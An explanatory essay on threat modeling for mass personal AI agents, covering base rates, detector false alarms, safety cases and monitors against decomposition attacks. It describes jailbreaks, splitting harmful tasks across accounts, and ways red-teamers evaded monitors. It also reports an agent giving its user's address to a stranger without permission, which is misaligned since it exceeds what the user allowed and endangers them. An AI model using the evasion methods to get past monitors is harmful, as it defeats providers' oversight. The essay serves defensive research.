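# Threat modeling when billions of people each direct a capable AI agent

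## What a threat model is, and what changes when everyone has an agent

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong in a system. It identifies what needs protecting, who or what could harm it, by what route, and where someone could block that route. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) traces much of the practice to work on software at Microsoft from about 1999 and notes that the same kind of questioning suits anything, even crossing a busy street.

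In a threat model for spam email, the things to protect are the usefulness of a mailbox and the money of whoever reads it. The threat is a sender who pays so close to nothing per message that one sale in many thousands covers the cost. The route runs from the sender's machine through a mail server to the recipient's mail company, into the inbox, and to a reader who clicks and pays. Defenders can interrupt the attack at any step. The sender's mail company can cap how many messages an account sends, the recipient's mail company can filter them, and a bank can refuse to handle the spammer's card payments. None of these defenses requires finding the spammer, which is a large part of why it helps to write the route down.

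Practitioners often use another set of four questions, which describe the process of threat modeling rather than its result. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by fifteen security and privacy practitioners, a team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did the job well enough. The first two answers supply the thing to protect, the threat and the route, and the third supplies the cut.

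The broad question "What can go wrong?" is useful here because much of the harm that a billion agents could do needs no attacker, and a model that starts from attackers would miss it. Shostack defends the open wording because it allows more kinds of answer, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against exaggerated attention to adversaries. Computer security commonly separates attacks from misbehavior without an attacker. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes a threat model as an account of the attackers who might try to subvert a system, their capabilities and their aims, and calls misbehavior without an attacker safety.

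### Agents and the parties around them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions (browsing, sending, buying, writing code) toward a goal someone gave it. As Rescorla describes it, a program around the model, called the wrapper, sends the model the user's request and a list of tools with a description of each. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call. The wrapper runs any tool the model calls and sends back the result, and this repeats until the model gives an answer. For example, to set up a meeting with two colleagues, an agent calls one tool to check their calendars and another to create the invitation, then tells the user that the meeting is scheduled, though the user may not see the steps in between.

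Some AI systems are more agentic than others. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a GPT-4-era OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, measures how agentic a system is by the complexity of its goal and environment, how well it adapts to surprises, and how little supervision it needs.

A refund request illustrates the parties involved when an agent acts. Dots are OpenAI's personal agents. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a TV its user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user is the agent's principal, a person or organization whose instructions it acts on. An end user is an individual principal who directs an agent for their own purposes, as distinct from the company that deploys it. OpenAI is the provider,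 the company that runs the model behind the agent and sees the requests sent to that model. (Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer of a model from the deployer who builds a product on it. OpenAI is both for dots.) The store is the receiving service, which can be any website, office, court, market or mailbox on which an agent acts. A third party is anyone else the action affects, such as another customer whose complaint now waits behind the refund request.

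### A few known operators, or everyone

Rescorla lists the mutually suspicious parties in an AI deployment: the model provider, the sources of training data, the model's customers, and the outside data and systems the model interacts with. Customers are a single entry in this list, however many there are, and the examples of what a malicious one might do are generating child abuse imagery and getting help with a bioweapon. A single customer could pose either danger, but the number of customers also changes the threat model.

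Suppose a provider has two hundred customers, all of them companies whose legal names it knows. It can write limits into a contract, read the logs, send an auditor, and cut off a customer that breaks the terms. If something goes badly wrong, the provider can trace it to a firm with an address and assets, and the firm knows this in advance.

Now suppose it has a billion customers, all of them individuals. Spending one minute on each would take about 8,000 working years, so staff can no longer vet every customer. The terms of use still bind everyone on paper, but hardly anyone expects a lawsuit over them. An account may be tied to an email address or a payment card, but neither proves that accounts and people match one to one. The users also differ far more in language, skill and purpose than two hundred firms do, and a reporter and a stalker may type the same request. The provider has to rely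 on software that sorts people by their behavior, and with a billion users even a small error rate means many mistakes.

Real deployments mix the two. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reported that when OpenAI launched Dots, Pro and Business Premium subscribers got them directly, while Enterprise, education and healthcare customers could try them only if an administrator switched them on. By December, OpenAI had made Dots the default for its Enterprise customers as well. The provider can call an organization's administrator, but a person using an agent at home doesn't have one.

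### How far along this is

A billion people with capable personal agents is a projection, and the counts so far are much smaller, though they have grown quickly. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported internal data showing that, within weeks, more than 4 million people were using Muse in some way and more than 3 million, or about 0.3 percent of a billion, were giving it at least one prompt a week. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) gives figures from the market researcher Sensor Tower: more than 10 million US downloads within 40 days, a mark that only 11 other apps had reached. Downloads overstate Muse's popularity, since only 30 percent of US users were still using it after seven days and an estimated 39 percent of Meta's advertising spending in October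 went to promoting it.

Falling prices are the better reason to take the billion seriously. OpenAI first offered Dots in September, on a plan costing $100 a month. On December 2 it opened them to subscribers paying $20, and to Europe (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A month earlier, the company had called the agents "compute-heavy". It attributes the change to efficiency. On its test of harder everyday tasks, such as booking classes and ordering groceries, the newer model GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much to run as GPT-6 Astra, the model Dots started on. Investors may also be partly subsidizing the $20 price, since Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year. Competition also pushes prices down. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*, counts Muse, Dots and a research preview of Anthropic's Claude Duet, all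 within about six weeks.

Agent use has also shifted toward tools that act, meaning that they change something outside the agent. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read, those that reason and those that act. Acting tools rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Stein could not observe whether anyone ran a tool after downloading it. Software development accounted for 90 percent of the downloads, so the figures describe programmers much better than households.

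Personal agents also start work without a request. A dot might watch apartment listings or spot a rise in an internet bill. Each dot runs around the clock on its own cloud computer, and TechSpot reports that it can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users define what their dots may do on their own, but some limits are fixed, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). When a dot does research unasked, it uses read-only tools, so it cannot send messages, change anything in a connected app or control a browser. Any action that follows has to pass a separate check. Purchases need the user's approval, and users must change passwords themselves. Within these limits, dots are gaining more access. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that they can now sign in to websites through a password manager.

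In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would like help from Muse or Dots but will not connect them to email or banking. Outsiders could exploit the agents, or the agents could exceed their instructions. Muse has already given its user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited the stranger over.

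### Four ways a mass of users can cause harm

The Marketplace incident involves one agent and one user. The table sorts the kinds of harm that depend on very large numbers of both.

| How the harm arises | Who means harm | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| A rare ill-meaning user among many | That user | Someone has an agent piece together a former partner's new address from public web pages |
| One actor spread over many accounts | One actor behind many names | A restaurant owner runs 300 accounts, and the agent on each posts a different glowing review |
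| Many well-meaning users whose requests add up | Nobody | A TV drops in price, and the agents of everyone who bought one claim the difference the same morning |
| Many agents that fail, or fall to a hijacker, in the same way | Nobody, or an outsider | After an update, agents confuse day and month, and thousands of patients turn up on the wrong date |

In the first row, scale multiplies the number of people who might have a rare intention, so one too rare to turn up among two hundred firms turns up daily among a billion people. The restaurant owner's trick works differently. Each account posts one good review, which is ordinary behavior, so a provider that examines accounts one at a time will pass all 300.

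The TV owners are the oddest case because their claims are honest and the store promised to pay. Security people sometimes call this aggregate harm, meaning harm that appears only when many individually acceptable requests are combined. The store could probably afford its policy because most buyers never checked the price again, and their inattention was an unwritten limit on claims. If agents remove that limit, the store may drop price matching, and then the buyers lose too.

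The last row depends more on how similar the agents are than on how many there are. Many agents run on the same few models, and Stein points out that a fault in a widely used model passes to every agent built on it. Similarly, a trick that lets a hijacker take over one agent will tend to work on its copies. The rows overlap here, because someone who commands ten thousand hijacked agents is one actor behind many accounts, except that the accounts belong to real people with honest histories.

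How much of this has already happened varies by row. Misuse by individuals is well documented; Stein cites criminals who manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. In March 2026, half a year before Muse and Dots, Stein wrote that harms from the volume and similarity of agents, such as agents flooding government websites or emergency lines, were still mostly theoretical.

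### Four places to stop it

Shostack warns that some practitioners, worried about threats visible only in the system as a whole, keep widening their analysis, leaving a shrinking share that anyone can act on. The criticism is fair and applies to a system this large. The remedy is to tie each threat to a party that can stop it.

Shavit and colleagues give an example of a harm that several parties could have prevented. A user outside Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the power to spend, and the airline could have required a human's consent. They add that with so many parties involved, each can blame the others. When the harm comes from a mass of users, the candidates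 for preventing it are the agent itself, the provider, an identity layer, and the receiving service. Individual users can mostly do little, because they can't see that half a million others are asking for the same thing.

The agent can refuse, ask a question, or choose a gentler way to reach the goal. It has the most information about what its principal wants, but usually none about what other people's agents are doing. The approval steps in Dots work at this level. They protect a user from a bad purchase, but they don't help the store with the price-match policy, because each user sincerely approves their own claim.

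The provider can compare activity across accounts, so it can notice that 300 reviewers write at the same hours and suspend them. But it sees only what passes through its own servers. A user can take part of a job to a rival company, or run an open model (one whose inner workings are public) on their own hardware, where no provider sees the requests.

An identity layer is whatever ties an account or an agent to a person or organization, such as a payment card, a checked passport or a signed credential. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes verifiable credentials as part of the basis for trust in markets where agents deal with one another. An identity layer is useful mainly because other defenses depend on it. A limit of five requests per person, for example, does little if one person can open fifty accounts. But identity doesn't show what its holder intends,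 and a million properly identified people can still overwhelm an office with requests.

The receiving service is the only party that sees the traffic from every provider at once, and it knows best how much it can handle, but it sees very little of why a request was made. Amazon has already blocked Muse's attempts to shop, arguing that the agent failed to identify itself properly, and TechSpot reports that Amazon is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. A retailer may have commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out of its store, so the case is weak evidence of any danger, but it does show that a large service can block agents, including those of honest shoppers. A county records office facing the same traffic would have far fewer engineers than Amazon, and it may have no right to refuse a citizen's request.

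## How rare intentions and rare errors add up over a billion users

Suppose one user in a billion sets an agent to some seriously harmful task in a given year. A provider with ten thousand users would expect to wait about a hundred thousand years for the first case, while a provider with a billion users would expect roughly one a year.

### Two formulas

Let N be the number of users and p the probability that a given user does the harmful thing in a year. The expected number of users who do it that year is N × p, the sum of their individual probabilities. This holds even if users influence one another.

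The chance of at least one case takes another step. A given user does nothing harmful with probability 1 − p. If users act independently, the chance that all of them do nothing is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small this is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), which means that only the product N × p matters. With p at one in a billion per year:

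| Users | Expected cases per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 3 billion | 3 | 95% |

The relevant column depends on the harm. Each case of stalking or fraud hurts a few people, so the measure to use is the expected number of cases multiplied by the damage per case. If a single success would be a catastrophe, the last column matters more.

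Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose users come in groups of ten who share a forum, and either the whole group acts or nobody in it does. A billion users then make 100 million groups. The expected number of cases is still one a year, but the chance of any case at all drops to 9.5 percent, and when a case comes, it comes with nine others. Not knowing p has a similar effect. If p is equally likely to be zero or two in a billion, its average is one in a billion, yet the chance of at least one case is 43 percent and not 63. Clustering makes quiet years more common and bad years worse, so a provider that staffs for the average year will be short of people when a news story or a newly published trick sets many users off together. (Agents that share a model are linked even more tightly than members of a forum.)

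### Arguments from large numbers

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a history in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Hardly anybody wants to destroy a city, but people vary enough that a few would do it out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity, even at great harm to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". One bomb wouldn't end civilization, but if billions of people could make one, there would plausibly be hundreds of bombers.

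In this argument, a more destructive weapon can threaten civilization even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions from a single release, one success would be enough, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at preventive policing or global governance. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

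*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) estimates how long a civilization survives when one success is enough to end it. If E people can each end civilization, and each does so with probability P per year, civilization survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(E × y). Setting this to one half gives a median survival time of about 0.7 / (E × P) years. With a million such people and P at one in a billion, the median is 700 years, and the cumulative risk reaches 1 percent after ten years.

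Nobody has measured P, and a tenfold change in P changes the answer tenfold. Sotos has better grounds for E. About 180,000 people published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, which gives a rough idea of how many could exploit some future technique. But E counts only people who can both make the weapon and deliver it. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although bomb designs are fairly well known. By the same standard, explaining a design to a user does not by itself add that user to E. Sotos also holds E constant, which may be too optimistic. If E grew by 1 percent a year, a median of 600 years would shrink to about 190.

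The same arithmetic applies to people who mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want only the common good, and any of whom can take some step alone. Each person estimates the step's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful step will therefore happen if just one person overestimates its value by enough. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. One grazier, Thomas Austin, brought some in, thinking a few could do little harm, and the rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

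In the paper's worked case, the true value of the step is −1, and people's errors in estimating it follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the step worthwhile, and with four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is about one half. With a billion people, someone is likely to take even a far worse step. If its true value is −6, about one person in a billion will misjudge it as worthwhile, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 63 percent. Real people probably make more extreme misjudgments than a normal curve predicts, so I'd treat that figure as low.

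Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in such situations hold back from acting alone, for instance by deferring to the law, imagining how the whole group would vote, or acting only when they estimate that the action's value is clearly positive. They also raise the objection that Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same access presumably would not have, and that much of what people now call progress began with mavericks. The blog post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this objection. Another post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, replies that the curse is not an inherent flaw of collective action, because people who allow for their own fallibility act more cautiously. That is right, but such caution is hard to expect of a billion people, most of whom will not know how many others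 are considering the same action.

### What p is made of

p already accounts for the fact that almost nobody wants to cause a catastrophe. It helps to split p into parts. To carry out a harmful plan, a person has to want to do it, know how, get whatever it requires, and keep going without getting caught.

Suppose one person in a million has the motive to cause harm, and one in a thousand of those has the skill. A billion people would then produce an expected one case a year. If agents gave everyone the skill, the expected number would rise to a thousand, even though no more people meant harm. If the attack also required a controlled material that only one in a thousand of them could obtain, the number would fall back to one. The effect of agents therefore depends on which barrier was stopping people. A biological weapon requires many more physical materials than online fraud does.

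Robin Hanson doubts that the barriers have been falling. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post replying to Bostrom, says that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups have become more destructive over time, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. It quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. Hanson also worries that extreme, unlikely scenarios are a bad basis for policy.

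For hacking, the evidence since then counts against Hanson. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker with stolen access keys and several profit-seeking individuals, each of whom sustained attacks on many victims that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what a lone actor can now do but not how many do it. The cases also concern stolen data, so the claim about killing still stands.

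Defenders can use agents too. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them. But the ratio counts uses, and one scammer's message may go to thousands of people. Attackers also adapt. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it until those products no longer detected it.

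How much a defense helps also depends on the starting value of N × p. A defense that stops nine attempts in ten cuts an expected thousand frauds to a hundred, and it cuts the 63 percent chance of a single catastrophe to 9.5 percent. Both are large gains. But if a thousand people a year could attempt the catastrophe, a hundred would still succeed, and the chance of at least one success would hardly change.

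### Why most alarms are false

A provider might try to find users who intend harm before they act. Suppose one user in a million intends harm, or a thousand in a billion. The provider's detector catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless users. It would then flag 990 of the thousand, along with about a million harmless people.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged user really is ill-meaning:

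P(ill-meaning given a flag) = true flags / all flags = 990 / (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.1%

About one flag in a thousand is correct. At ten minutes per flag, staff would need more than 80 working years to review them all. So few flags are correct because the base rate, the share of users who mean harm, is so low. When harmless users outnumber the others by a million to one, even a tiny error rate among the harmless users produces far more false flags than correct ones.

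Computer security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, only about 2 percent are real.

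Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems, and the billion-user example supports this. Catching all thousand ill-meaning users instead of 990 would barely change the share of flags that are correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in a million would raise that share to about half. Even that might not be enough for the people who answer the alarms. Axelsson argued from studies of power stations and factories that most operators lose faith in a device when half its alarms are false.

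A second check helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If another detector of the same quality screens the million or so flagged users, it will flag 980 who mean harm and about 1,000 who are harmless, so roughly half of its flags will be correct.

Real checks are rarely independent, because they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. If a filter flags a crime novelist for asking how long a poison takes to act, a second model that reads the whole conversation will probably flag the novelist too. If the second model wrongly flags 10 percent of the million harmless users who reach it, 100,000 of them remain and only about one flag in a hundred is correct. Checks also tend to miss the same people, since someone who has learned to sound innocent to one model will often sound innocent to another. A second check therefore adds most when it uses different information, such as payment records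 or a comparison with other accounts.

A provider can get some of that information by waiting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, under which a firm does not act on every signal immediately. Waiting spares harmless users but gives a real intruder longer to work. A provider can also vary its response. When one flag in a thousand is correct, it can still reasonably have the agent ask a question or decline a single request, but closing a million accounts to stop 990 people is much harder to defend.

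### What providers have counted

The one-in-a-million figure was made up, and the best published numbers on a rare condition among users concern distress, not malice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. A partly overlapping 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million. At that scale, about 560,000 people show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.2 million have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent.

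These estimates come from detectors, so the base-rate problem affects them too. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of users, those errors would make up most of a measured rate of 0.07 percent. OpenAI compares the difficulty to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and warns that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly.

Counts of banned accounts are larger and harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans for January to June 2026, more than sixteen times the 690,000 that the 2025 edition reported for the same months a year earlier. Malicious use did not necessarily grow as much, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported region, and one person can open many accounts.

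Appeals are a poor measure of how many bans were mistaken. According to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. Fewer than 4 percent of bans led to an appeal, and about 3 percent of appeals succeeded. A harmless user may move to another company instead of appealing, and a spammer with a hundred accounts may not bother to appeal either.

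Narrower counts are more informative about particular harms. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for child exploitation, in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. At that rate, a provider needs a permanent process for handling such cases.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 Claude accounts used for hacking that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They picked accounts with enough detail to match against a standard catalogue of attack techniques, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common hackers are among Claude's users. Hackers used more than two-thirds of the accounts to build tools such as malware, but only 54 to move from machine to machine inside a network they had broken into. Those 54 accounts had higher risk scores on average.

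The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. The most dangerous accounts often looked ordinary in the number and type of techniques they used, but stood out in how they chained the steps together. A detector with an average catch rate of 99 percent may therefore have a much lower rate for the most dangerous users.

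### From attempts to an estimate of risk

A provider that can't identify every ill-meaning user may still be able to argue that its safeguards keep the danger low. Engineers would call this a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to do something dangerous from those based on safeguards around a model that could do it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through a case of the second kind.

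Their model starts with a, the number of serious attempts per year, and D, the expected damage from each success. An attempt means that a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks on the plan. People differ in how long they will persist, and the chance of success grows with the time spent. The yearly risk is

risk = a × D × (chance of success, averaged over how long people persist)

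The developer calculates this once for a world without the AI assistant and once for a world with it. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

The developer measures safeguards by how much time they add for someone seeking harmful answers. It pays a red team to try to get such answers out of the assistant and records how long each one takes. Real bans would keep interrupting the exercise, so the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

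As an invented example, suppose 100 people a year make an attempt, of whom 90 will spend one month on it and 10 will spend six. Without the assistant, the one-month people never succeed and the six-month people succeed 1 percent of the time, for 0.1 successes a year. An unguarded assistant raises the odds to 2 percent and 10 percent, for 2.8 successes a year. Now suppose the assistant is guarded, and dodging filters and replacing banned accounts takes two months for every month of useful work. The one-month people get ten days of real help, which is too little for any of them to succeed. The six-month people get two months of help, and if that gives them a 4 percent chance, there are 0.4 successes a year. The guarded assistant therefore adds 0.3 successes a year, compared with 2.7 for the unguarded one.

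The number of users affects the risk through a. If the user base grows tenfold and attempts grow with it, the same safeguards allow ten times the added risk, so a provider that wants to hold risk steady has to make evasion harder as it grows. A larger user base also includes more people hunting for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on everything, all attackers lose less time to the safeguards at once, and the risk model's assumption of independent attempts fails. Clymer and colleagues simulate such a leak. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, so a developer who can respond within one month can act before then.

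They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they say such a case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests or happen within days. Personal agents make the case harder still. The model assumes that delay discourages people because it takes up their time, which fits someone typing questions into a chat window. An agent that works through the night takes very little of its user's time, and if it will also retry failed requests and open replacement accounts, the two lost months in the example may cost the attacker only money.

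## Harmful projects split into harmless-looking requests

A detector that reads one request at a time can only find harm that is visible in a single request. Some harmful projects consist entirely of requests that many people also make for harmless reasons. Researchers use the term "decomposition" for splitting a harmful task into such requests.

In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) recounts that he had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A filter strict enough to refuse that question would also refuse it when families asked while planning a Fourth of July party.

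If a filter checks each request separately, improving it won't help it distinguish an attacker from a thousand harmless users who type the same sentence. It must either allow the attacker's request or block the harmless users too. The differences between these users are outside the sentence, in what else they ask and what they do with the answers.

David Glukhov and colleagues described the problem in 2023, and in 2024 they gave a formal account of how forbidden information can leak through a series of permitted answers. The same year, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that a person can do a harmful task by combining two models that each seem safe, one because it is too weak to do the task and the other because it refuses. The person uses the weak model to pass harmless-looking subtasks to the strong one.

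In a 2025 study, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues wrote hard biology and hacking questions that strong models refuse. GPT-5 answered about 1 percent of the biology questions when asked directly, but 48 percent of the harmless-looking pieces they were split into. Llama Guard 3, a common safety filter, could hardly tell the pieces from ordinary questions. Given one of each, it ranked the piece as more suspicious about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training it on examples raised this to 76 percent.

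Stateful monitoring, which keeps a record of a user's earlier requests, helped more. For each user, the researchers kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests and had a larger model read them together. That model scored 71 percent when judging single requests and 86 percent when judging users. The test assumed that the provider could trace all of a person's requests to one account.

### A monitor that reads across accounts

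Attackers don't have to stay on one account. In a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, hackers used its coding agent against about thirty targets and divided the work into tasks that looked like routine defensive security. Anthropic uncovered the operation afterward by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this while requests are still arriving. It has four steps:

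1. An ordinary safety model reads the request and the conversation around it, and scores how suspicious they look from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centers of its existing clusters, which hold requests from all accounts. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
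4. In rare cases, a language model reads the most suspicious requests in the cluster together and decides whether to allow the new one. This happens if the new request looks bad but not bad enough to refuse outright, or if the cluster has gathered enough suspicious requests from different sessions.

The monitor compares each new request with a relatively small number of cluster centers, because comparing it with millions of stored conversations would take too long.

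Grouping requests into clusters also lets weak signals add up. As an invented example, suppose the monitor refuses any request that scores 0.9 or higher, and has the language model read a cluster once its five highest scores total 2.5. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.5, would all pass an ordinary filter, but after the fifth, the model would read the whole cluster. The model is instructed to give more weight to a pattern that spans several sessions than to repetition within one.

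Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on hacking campaigns spread over many accounts, which they hid among harmless conversations from coding agents and web chats.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
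| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

At a more sensitive setting, with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 85 percent of campaigns and refused 4.3 percent of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had to refuse 9 percent to catch as many. The new monitor also detected campaigns about 30 percent earlier. In the slowest cases, attackers completed about 25 harmful steps before the new monitor stopped one, compared with 37 for the ordinary monitor. The new monitor added negligible delay for about 99 percent of traffic, because few requests reach its slow fourth step.

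These figures count a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its requests, but one refusal may not stop the campaign. Both monitors did worse in heavier traffic, and Brown and colleagues report that the new monitor's advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. A real service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Wrongly refusing 1.5 percent of a billion conversations would interrupt 15 million of them.

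Six people then spent two months trying to beat the monitor, with a full view of its scores and clusters. They found that related requests could end up in neighboring clusters, which delayed review, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to check several nearby clusters and remove duplicates. During the exercise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who find a promising one tend to try variants from several accounts. Brown and colleagues still say that the monitor does not solve the problem, since someone who works hard enough can hide the evidence and complete part of a task.

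Detecting a harmful campaign is also easier than flagging it at the right moment. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on transcripts in which a user splits a harmful task within one conversation. They marked the stretch between the agent's first harmful commitment and its achievement of the harmful goal, and gave a monitor credit only if its first flag fell within that stretch. An earlier flag interrupts work that is still harmless, and a later one may come after data has been stolen. The better monitors were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones, but all 17 setups were poor at timing the flag.

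### Counting what an account has obtained

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose tracking what a user has obtained and treating the user's apparent intent as a separate signal. They argue that a user can easily give a false reason for a request, but it is harder to disguise what the agent produced.

Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads only the agent's side of the conversation and marks which components the agent supplied. Magnet adds these to the user's inventory and flags the user once the inventory covers a large enough share of any one list. For example, if an attack has five components, and one session supplies the first and third while another supplies the third and fourth, the user has three of the five. Repeated components and harmless sessions add nothing to the inventory, so they can't displace earlier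 evidence.

In a test on 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75 percent of attackers, while a detector that judged each session separately caught 45 percent. On F1, a measure that combines the share of attackers caught with the share of flags that are correct, Magnet scored 84.0 percent and the single-session detector scored 61.0 percent. A third detector, which gave a model the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history, scored 81.8 percent. The gain therefore seems to come more from looking across sessions than from keeping an inventory.

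The test set had similar numbers of attackers and harmless users, so a far smaller share of flags would be correct on a real service, where attackers are rare. An inventory that only grows may also cause trouble, because a web developer who uses an agent every day could, over the years, collect most of the components of some attack without ever putting them together. Magnet also recognizes only attacks that an expert has already broken down.

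Isak and Dressman's largest assumption is that the attacker stays on one account. They leave to future research the case of attackers who spread their work over several accounts, and suggest that payment details or device fingerprints might link those accounts.

### A limit on every monitor

Both designs need linkage, a provider's ability to tell that several requests or accounts belong to the same actor. Magnet relies on the account for this, while the cross-account monitor relies on similar content. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, asked how well any monitor could do against someone whose accounts the provider cannot link. Their answer uses three terms:

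- A **linkable group** is a set of requests that the service can connect, for instance through a shared account or similar timing.
- An **access coalition** is a party that can bring all the answers it receives together in one place. One person with three unconnected accounts is one access coalition but three linkable groups.
- A **matched benign request** asks for something that a harmful project also needs, but the person who sends it never combines the answer with the other parts of that project.

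Suppose a harmful project needs pieces A, B and C, and three new accounts each ask for one. This is harmless if the accounts belong to three strangers, but if they belong to one person, that person now has all three pieces. The service receives the same requests in the same order either way, so any rule it follows will treat the two cases alike. A more powerful model doesn't help, because it would still be drawing conclusions from identical requests.

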